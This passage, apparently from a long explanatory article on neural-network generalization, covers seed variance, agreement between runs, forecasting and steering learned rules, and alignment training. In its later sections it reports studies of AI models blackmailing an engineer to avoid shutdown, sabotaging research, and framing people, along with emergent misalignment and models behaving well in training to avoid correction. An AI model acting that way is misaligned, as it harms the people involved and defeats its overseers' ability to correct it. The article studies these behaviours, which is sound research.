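| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Images on which two runs disagree, ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Images on which two runs disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

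Accuracy on pixelated images varied about 24 times as much between random seeds as accuracy on ordinary images, and a run's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on altered ones. This is compatible with the near-perfect linear relationships between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data reported in 2021, because those relationships hold across models whose accuracy on familiar data differs by tens of percentage points. Among runs that differ by only a tenth of a point, such a relationship predicts almost no difference in accuracy on unfamiliar data, and most of the remaining variation comes from whatever the training data did not determine.

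Recent speech models vary in the same way. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech recognizer with six seeds. The best and worst runs differed in the share of words they got wrong by 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. For a model with a speech-to-text component four times as large, the gaps were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The larger model was trained with only three seeds, and fewer runs tend to have a smaller range, so this doesn't show that larger models are more consistent.

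When runs fall into distinct groups, the average across seeds may not be close to the score of any group. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that on some tasks, runs either succeed or fail, with few results in between. The probability of success rises gradually with network size. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 10. If the share of successful runs grows from 40 to 60 per cent, the average rises from 42 to 58 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 10 to 90. In terms of the first limit, the $p_i$ have changed and the $a_i$ have not. Someone who trained only one network of each size could easily mistake this for a sudden new ability.

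### What agreement says about the number of rules

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two networks follow the same rule. If two networks each classify 70 of 100 signs correctly, they could be right on the same 70, or they could share only 40 correct answers and disagree on the other 60. On ObjectNet, for example, the runs trained only on ImageNet had almost identical accuracy, yet any two of them disagreed on about half the images.

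The straight lines don't show that models share a rule either. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an image with stored examples, can fall on the same line as a neural network, which works quite differently. Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation that a line can appear under a mild shift if a weaker model rarely gets an input right that a stronger model gets wrong. This doesn't require a shared rule, only that roughly the same inputs are difficult for different models.

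Agreement on individual answers is more informative, especially when the answers are wrong. On familiar data, two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs gave the same label 93.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 72 per cent. All 100 runs got the same 526 of 9,815 examples wrong, though some of those examples were arguably mislabelled.

The networks were clearly not answering arbitrarily on ObjectNet's unfamiliar images either. Two runs trained only on ImageNet agreed on 49.1 per cent of the images, but they can't both have been right on more than about 25.9 per cent, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent. Independent errors spread evenly over the more than one hundred classes would coincide on less than 1 per cent. Part of the networks' agreement arises because some objects look alike.

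The runs don't seem to form a few groups, though. The share of ObjectNet images on which two runs disagreed reportedly varied by only 0.3 points. If that is the standard deviation across pairs, almost every pair disagreed about equally often. If there were two groups, pairs within a group would have disagreed much less often than pairs from different groups. The grouping procedure would therefore count either one generalization or 50, depending on whether 49 per cent agreement is enough to call two runs alike. The BERT runs fit the few-rules reading better because they do fall into two clusters, although their behaviour also varies by degrees within each one.

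Networks can agree often and still be inaccurate. When OOD accuracy follows a straight line against in-distribution accuracy, the rate at which two networks agree tends to follow a line with the same slope and intercept, so researchers can estimate OOD accuracy without OOD labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that this fails when the training data contain a misleading correlation. Accuracy then follows a crescent, and agreement follows another crescent above it. The networks agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, as expected if they share a shortcut.

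### Whether broader training data raises the limit

Broader data can improve a model's results in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can make the model follow a better rule on inputs that are still unfamiliar, or it can make fewer inputs unfamiliar. If a fraction $u$ of the inputs a model meets in use are OOD, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-u)\,a_{\text{ID}} + u\,a_{\text{OOD}}.$$

A model that reads signs might be 95 per cent accurate on familiar signs and 64 per cent accurate on unfamiliar ones. If broader training reduces the unfamiliar share from 20 to 5 per cent, overall accuracy rises from 88.8 to about 93.5 per cent, even though the model is no better at reading the signs that are still unfamiliar. Accuracy on those could even fall if the remaining signs are the strangest. To find out whether the model has learned a better rule, researchers have to test it on a kind of input that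 the broader training data still lacked.

In the 2021 comparison, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps when a wildlife camera is in a new place but not when every picture comes from a satellite. If so, extra data helps most when it varies the property that later changes.

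They also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without any fine-tuning. These networks lost less accuracy on the new photographs than the basic line predicts, so part of the usual drop seems to come from training on one particular dataset. The networks still lost some accuracy, which suggests the new photographs are also harder.

In D'Amour and colleagues' table, the larger network, which was pretrained on 300 million images, did much better than the smaller one on every unfamiliar test, and two runs of it disagreed half as often on ObjectNet. But its accuracy on images with altered contrast varied more between seeds than the smaller network's did, so the training data still didn't fully determine how it generalized. Because the networks differed in size as well as data, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra images. It also can't show how many of those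 images resembled the ones in the tests.

This uncertainty is greater for models trained on data from across the web. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, without further training, on the subsets that had produced downward trends, and found upward trends. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the models had not been explicitly trained on either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, so both could be OOD for them. Many of the datasets are also public, so both could equally have been in the training data.

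There is better evidence that variety in the training data can improve the learned rule itself. Zhao, Qi and colleagues' traffic-sign models stayed fairly accurate on regions held out of training. Once their training covered a wide enough range of directions, Goddard and colleagues' transformers began to handle directions far from any they had seen.

Broader training data can also let a model distinguish between possible worlds. In the caption example, a model trained on plenty of French can identify whether a caption repeats the pictogram or cancels it. The two worlds now differ on some of its training data, so the 85 per cent limit doesn't apply.

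## Predicting and changing which generalization a network adopts

If a network has only a few likely generalizations, researchers should be able to list them, predict which one training will produce, and steer training towards another if they prefer it. Most of the experiments so far identified a network's rule only after training it and testing it on unfamiliar inputs. To predict the rule, researchers have to identify it before that test, from the training data or from how the network handles familiar inputs.

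### Forecasting from the shape of internal activity

When networks have about the same accuracy on familiar data, that accuracy is little help in predicting which will do best on unfamiliar data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked inside the networks for a better indicator, which they calculated from familiar images alone.

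Just before its final layer, an image classifier has turned each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. The images of one class form a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues describe these clouds with three measures. The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, with most weight on the points that matter for telling classes apart. The effective radius $R$ is the cloud's spread relative to its centre. The utility $\Psi$ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds in a way that does little to separate them. The three are related by

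$$N = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

where $P$ is the number of classes. $N$ is the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can project the clouds at random and still have at least an even chance of separating them with a flat boundary.

With two classes, $D = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Psi = 0.9$, $N$ is about 11. Lowering $D$ to 8 reduces $N$ to about 9, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that networks with a lower dimension do worse on new classes. They hypothesize that such a network has specialized too much and relies on a small set of features.

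The researchers trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and seed. All the networks scored above 99 per cent on the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on new ones. To test a network on unfamiliar classes, the researchers froze it and trained a new final layer to recognize those classes from its internal features. Networks with low dimension and low utility tended to do worse on this test, across architectures, network sizes and two sets of new classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance on the unfamiliar classes. But when the new images were distorted versions of the familiar classes, CIFAR-10 accuracy was the best predictor, which is consistent with the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found.

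A more realistic test used published ImageNet networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights, where the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues give results for 14 architectures on which their measures clearly favoured one set, which was the older one in 13 cases. Across nine new datasets, the favoured weights did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing weights by ImageNet accuracy would have been right only about a third of the time.

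This result is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The measures correctly indicated that the newer weights usually transfer worse, but this is close to being one correct forecast repeated 13 times. On the two largest networks, they were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind wouldn't identify the rule a network follows. A sign classifier that relies on colour and one that relies on shape could have clouds of the same dimension. The test also gives the network a new final layer trained on labels for the new classes, so it measures how much useful information the features contain, not how the original network would classify unfamiliar inputs.

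### Training a model to forecast its own answers

With a language model, a forecast can be much more specific, because the model can write out its predicted answers. The simplest method is to put some of the fine-tuning examples in the prompt, ask an unrelated question, and use the model's answer as a prediction of how it would answer after training on those examples. This works poorly for unfamiliar questions. For instance, emergent misalignment appears when a model is fine-tuned on harmful examples but not when the examples are only in its prompt.

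One group of researchers trained models to predict how they would answer questions after fine-tuning. They built 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice, each on one subject, such as careers or personal finance. To create a training example, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on, say, the career dataset and asked it how much to invest. The copy might answer that one should put everything into the stock market. The researchers then showed the original model a few of the career examples followed by the investment question, and trained it to give the copy's answer.

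Half of the datasets supplied the 2,500 pairs of subjects used in this training. The tests used pairs in which at least one subject came from the other half. A language model rated how harmful each predicted answer and each real answer was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured the typical gap between the two ratings. They compared the trained forecaster with three simpler forecasts:

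- the untrained model's answers to the same prompts
- real answers on the right subject from copies fine-tuned on randomly chosen datasets
- real answers from the right copy, but on randomly chosen subjects.

A forecaster with 4 billion parameters beat all three. One with 0.5 billion lost to both forecasts that used real answers. The smaller experiment isn't very informative, because the fine-tuning dataset hardly affected that model's answers, which left almost nothing to forecast.

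The researchers then tried 100 datasets of minor beliefs and preferences. For example, a model trained to say that its dream job is being an artist may also say that it copes with stress through creative activities. A 14-billion-parameter forecaster predicted these generalizations fairly well, but a person might too, which the researchers recognize as the main gap in their results. They tried to reproduce more surprising cases, including several from Betley and colleagues' work on bird names and German city names, but most of these effects didn't appear in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they couldn't be used to test the forecasts.

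One example suggests that a forecaster might do poorly on a harder test. A small model learned to use the old German names of cities such as Danzig. It then named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the country that is too aggressive. Before this training, it had named Ukraine and Russia, respectively. A forecaster trained on unrelated subjects predicted that the trained model would name Belgium and Montenegro.

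The researchers expected the method to work partly because a handful of distinct characters can roughly describe how models generalize. That is close to the few-rules reading, but their results don't specifically support it, because a forecaster could equally well learn a smooth relationship between how harmful the training advice is and how harmful later answers are.

### Finding rules that ordinary training misses

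Training a network with many seeds shows which rules training tends to produce, but it can miss other rules that fit the data just as well. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each picture was enough to identify the collage's label, so at least four rules fitted the data. They trained 32 ordinary networks with different seeds, and repeated this five times. Every network used the handwritten digit and ignored the other pictures, so the effective number of generalizations was one.

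To find the others, Teney and colleagues trained a set of classifiers together and penalized them for relying on the same features. Let $f$ be a shared part of the network that turns image $k$ into features $h_k$, and let $g_i$ be the $i$-th classifier built on top of it. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(g_i \circ f) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k).$$

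The first term is the classifiers' total error on the training data. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h_k)$ measures how classifier $i$'s highest score responds to a small change in each feature, so it is large for the features the classifier relies on. The second term penalizes pairs of classifiers whose gradients point the same way, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two features, colour and shape. Two classifiers that use only colour both have the gradient (1, 0), so the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one switches to shape, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the dot product falls to 0. Both still fit the training data, where colour and shape agree. But on a sign with a new colour and a familiar shape, only the colour classifier's score changes. The penalty on this dot product therefore makes the classifiers disagree on unfamiliar inputs, although it uses only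 training inputs.

The table shows the best accuracy in a set of 32 networks when only one part of the collage was informative. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The last row gives the accuracy of a network trained on collages in which only that part predicted the label.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
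| With the diversity penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Trained on that part alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Most of the networks in the diverse sets specialized in one part of the collage. The penalty helped much less on real photographs of activities, where the training images might show people climbing rock and the test images people climbing ice. The best of 64 networks scored 67.1 per cent with the penalty and 64.9 per cent without it. Teney and colleagues picked the best network by its score on the test images, so these figures show what a perfect choice would achieve. They point out that the same training photographs could equally be used to train a network to recognize places, so choosing the right network takes information that the photographs don't contain.

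Leask, Armstrong and Gorman's *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* gives a simple example of making that choice. They recreated a well-known, probably invented story about an army's tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. They fine-tuned an image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The model learned to use brightness, which separated the training pictures perfectly, but it did badly on new pictures in which brightness and tanks no longer went together.

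Their algorithm then used the new, unlabeled pictures to find a second rule that fitted the original data. To learn what the two rules were, the researchers looked at the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. Two pictures were enough for them to see that the second classifier was the one they wanted. The demonstration consists of example pictures, without accuracy figures or details of the algorithm, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence that the method works in general.

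A short list of plausible rules would be valuable because a designer could choose among them with few labels. One label can decide between two rules that disagree about a picture. If 32 rules remain and each picture splits the remaining rules evenly, five yes-or-no labels leave one, since $2^5 = 32$. A designer choosing among billions of possible labellings without a list would need far more labels.

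### Why the list may not include the intended rule

Those five labels will narrow the 32 rules to one even if none of them is the rule the designer wanted. The designer can check for this by labeling a few more unfamiliar inputs and seeing whether the remaining rule gets them right.

Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that their method will find a robust rule. With too few classifiers, one may mix useful features with misleading ones, while with too many, each may learn only part of the intended rule. For example, a person recognizes a climber from posture, equipment and surroundings together, but a method that rewards classifiers for using different features could split these cues among them.

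The shared features also limit which rules can be on the list. If the part of the network that computes these features discards the text on signs, no classifier built on top of it can use that text. Some rules also require knowledge that the training didn't supply. If a network hasn't learned French, for example, training more classifiers on its features won't add "do what the French caption says" to the list.

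### Adding examples or removing a concept

The most direct way to change which rule a network learns is to add training examples on which the unwanted rule fails. If 1 per cent of the photographs in the red-pixel example had a yellow pixel instead, the reversing rule would get all of those wrong. The French and German tags in the language-tag experiments worked this way. But designers must know which rules fit the training data equally well and be able to label examples that distinguish them, and ruling out one unwanted rule leaves others that still fit. For example, a rule that reverses its answers only when the pixel is green still fits every photograph.

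Another approach leaves the data alone and removes an unwanted concept from the model's internal activity during fine-tuning. Suppose researchers have found a direction $v$, of length 1, along which the activity moves when the concept is present. At some layer, they replace the activity $h$ with

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v.$$

If a layer's activity is $h = (3, 1)$ and the concept's direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $v\cdot h = 2.6$, and removing the concept gives $h' = h - (v\cdot h)v = (1.44, -1.08)$. The new activity has no component along $v$, so later layers can't use that direction to fit the training examples. For a model learning to write insecure code, $v$ might represent malice. "Write insecure code" could then become the easiest behaviour to learn, because malice is unavailable. The researchers stop removing the concept after fine-tuning.

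This leaves the concept in the model. As with an input that is always zero, training doesn't change the weights that respond to the concept, so the model should react to it roughly as it did before. By contrast, the weight edits that disabled digit or pattern recognition damaged an ability the network already had. The approach depends on finding the right direction first, and if the concept also affects activity in other directions, training can still use it.

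Changing the training data so that a network's preferred rule no longer works helps only if the rule it adopts next is better. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiments, for example, networks used size once colour no longer predicted the label in training, so getting them to use shape would have required making size unpredictive as well.

### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Designers can't list every situation a general-purpose assistant will meet, so they need training that carries over to situations it didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared several kinds of training for this purpose. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude and other companies' models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged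 research or framed someone for a crime. The table shows the average rate across the three tests for Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | about 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 | 3% |
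| The same, with more examples | about 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

(A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The second row is surprising because the training examples closely resembled the tests, and the assistant behaved well in every example. For the third row, the researchers generated the responses with added instructions telling the model to be open about its uncertainty and to respect rules and human decisions, then removed these instructions before training. These responses discussed why the tempting action would be wrong, while in many of the earlier ones the model simply didn't take it.

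The advice in the last row differs more from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. Training on this advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, though the advice set was about 28 times smaller. The model trained on it also did better on a broader, automated check for misbehaviour. Training directly on test-like dilemmas seems to generalize less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

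The test-like dilemmas fit both a narrow generalization, "don't take the bait in an office drama like this one", and a broader one, "act on these principles". The advice data contain no such dramas, so the narrow generalization doesn't apply to them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it.

These results also don't cleanly separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the examples' quality. In the final and most important step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to match its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no further training. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the tone. The 19 per cent result does show that training on data about the right subject can have very little effect.

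Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. In a dramatic scenario where it could act on its own, the model may have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters in fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the tests when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

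They therefore tried to change that default. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well, none of them written to resemble the tests. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had apparently learned a description of the character without fully adopting it.

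OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and independent work, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI used a different model, documents and tests, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that training on documents about good behaviour isn't a reliable remedy in general.

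In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experiment, but it came seven months after Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*. Although Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over surprisingly far, that doesn't mean designers can usually predict which training will.

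### Whether safety should depend on such forecasts

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, argued in an online discussion that the safety of AI systems shouldn't rest on detailed claims about how they will generalize. He expects them to generalize differently from people, but thinks they may not need to get unfamiliar situations right to be safe, as long as they avoid actively doing harm. For example, a car that can't read a French sign could slow down and ask the driver for help.

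The other participant in that discussion accepted this for narrow tasks such as Go, but argued that a system with broad responsibilities could cause a catastrophe by mistake unless it generalizes as a person would. Christiano replied that he expects subtle mistakes with catastrophic results to be rare.

Avoiding harm still requires some generalization, since the car has to detect that the sign is unfamiliar and determine that slowing down is safe there. This is much less demanding than reading the sign correctly, and it may also be easier to train and test, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with networks that could decline to answer.

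*Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* argues the opposite, that safety will inevitably depend on generalization. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. Some dangerous models would also behave exactly as intended during training, for instance to avoid being corrected. Rewards can't distinguish such a model from a trustworthy one that behaves identically, so the result depends on which of them training tends to produce. The post proposes building a large set of tests, each pairing a narrow kind of training with a measure of some broader trait, and then finding which changes to training shift the results.

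In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says that developers have only "very crude" tools for controlling how models generalize, and that they may have few options if they are unlucky. He says he used to underrate scientific understanding and now thinks it should make up most alignment work. He worries that the current ways of shaping generalization could all fail together. Better data won't help if very capable models end up doing whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers arrange the details.

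ARC's own plan relies on a different kind of forecast. ARC hopes to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does on its training data, use that explanation to predict how the network will behave on other inputs, and use the predictions to train it better. Such a forecast could in principle expose a rule that no earlier experiment had revealed. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

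Experiments can test particular forecasts about generalization. In one that Christiano proposed, a language model that has read both English and French learns to answer English speakers' questions about the grammar and literal meaning of French sentences. The speakers can check these answers in reference books. The model then has to describe a sentence's tone, which they can't check. The training answers fit both the rule "report what you know" and the rule "say what these people will accept", and bilingual judges can find out which one the model follows. Christiano put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50 per cent or less. A sceptic in the same discussion thought a negative result more than 80 per cent likely.
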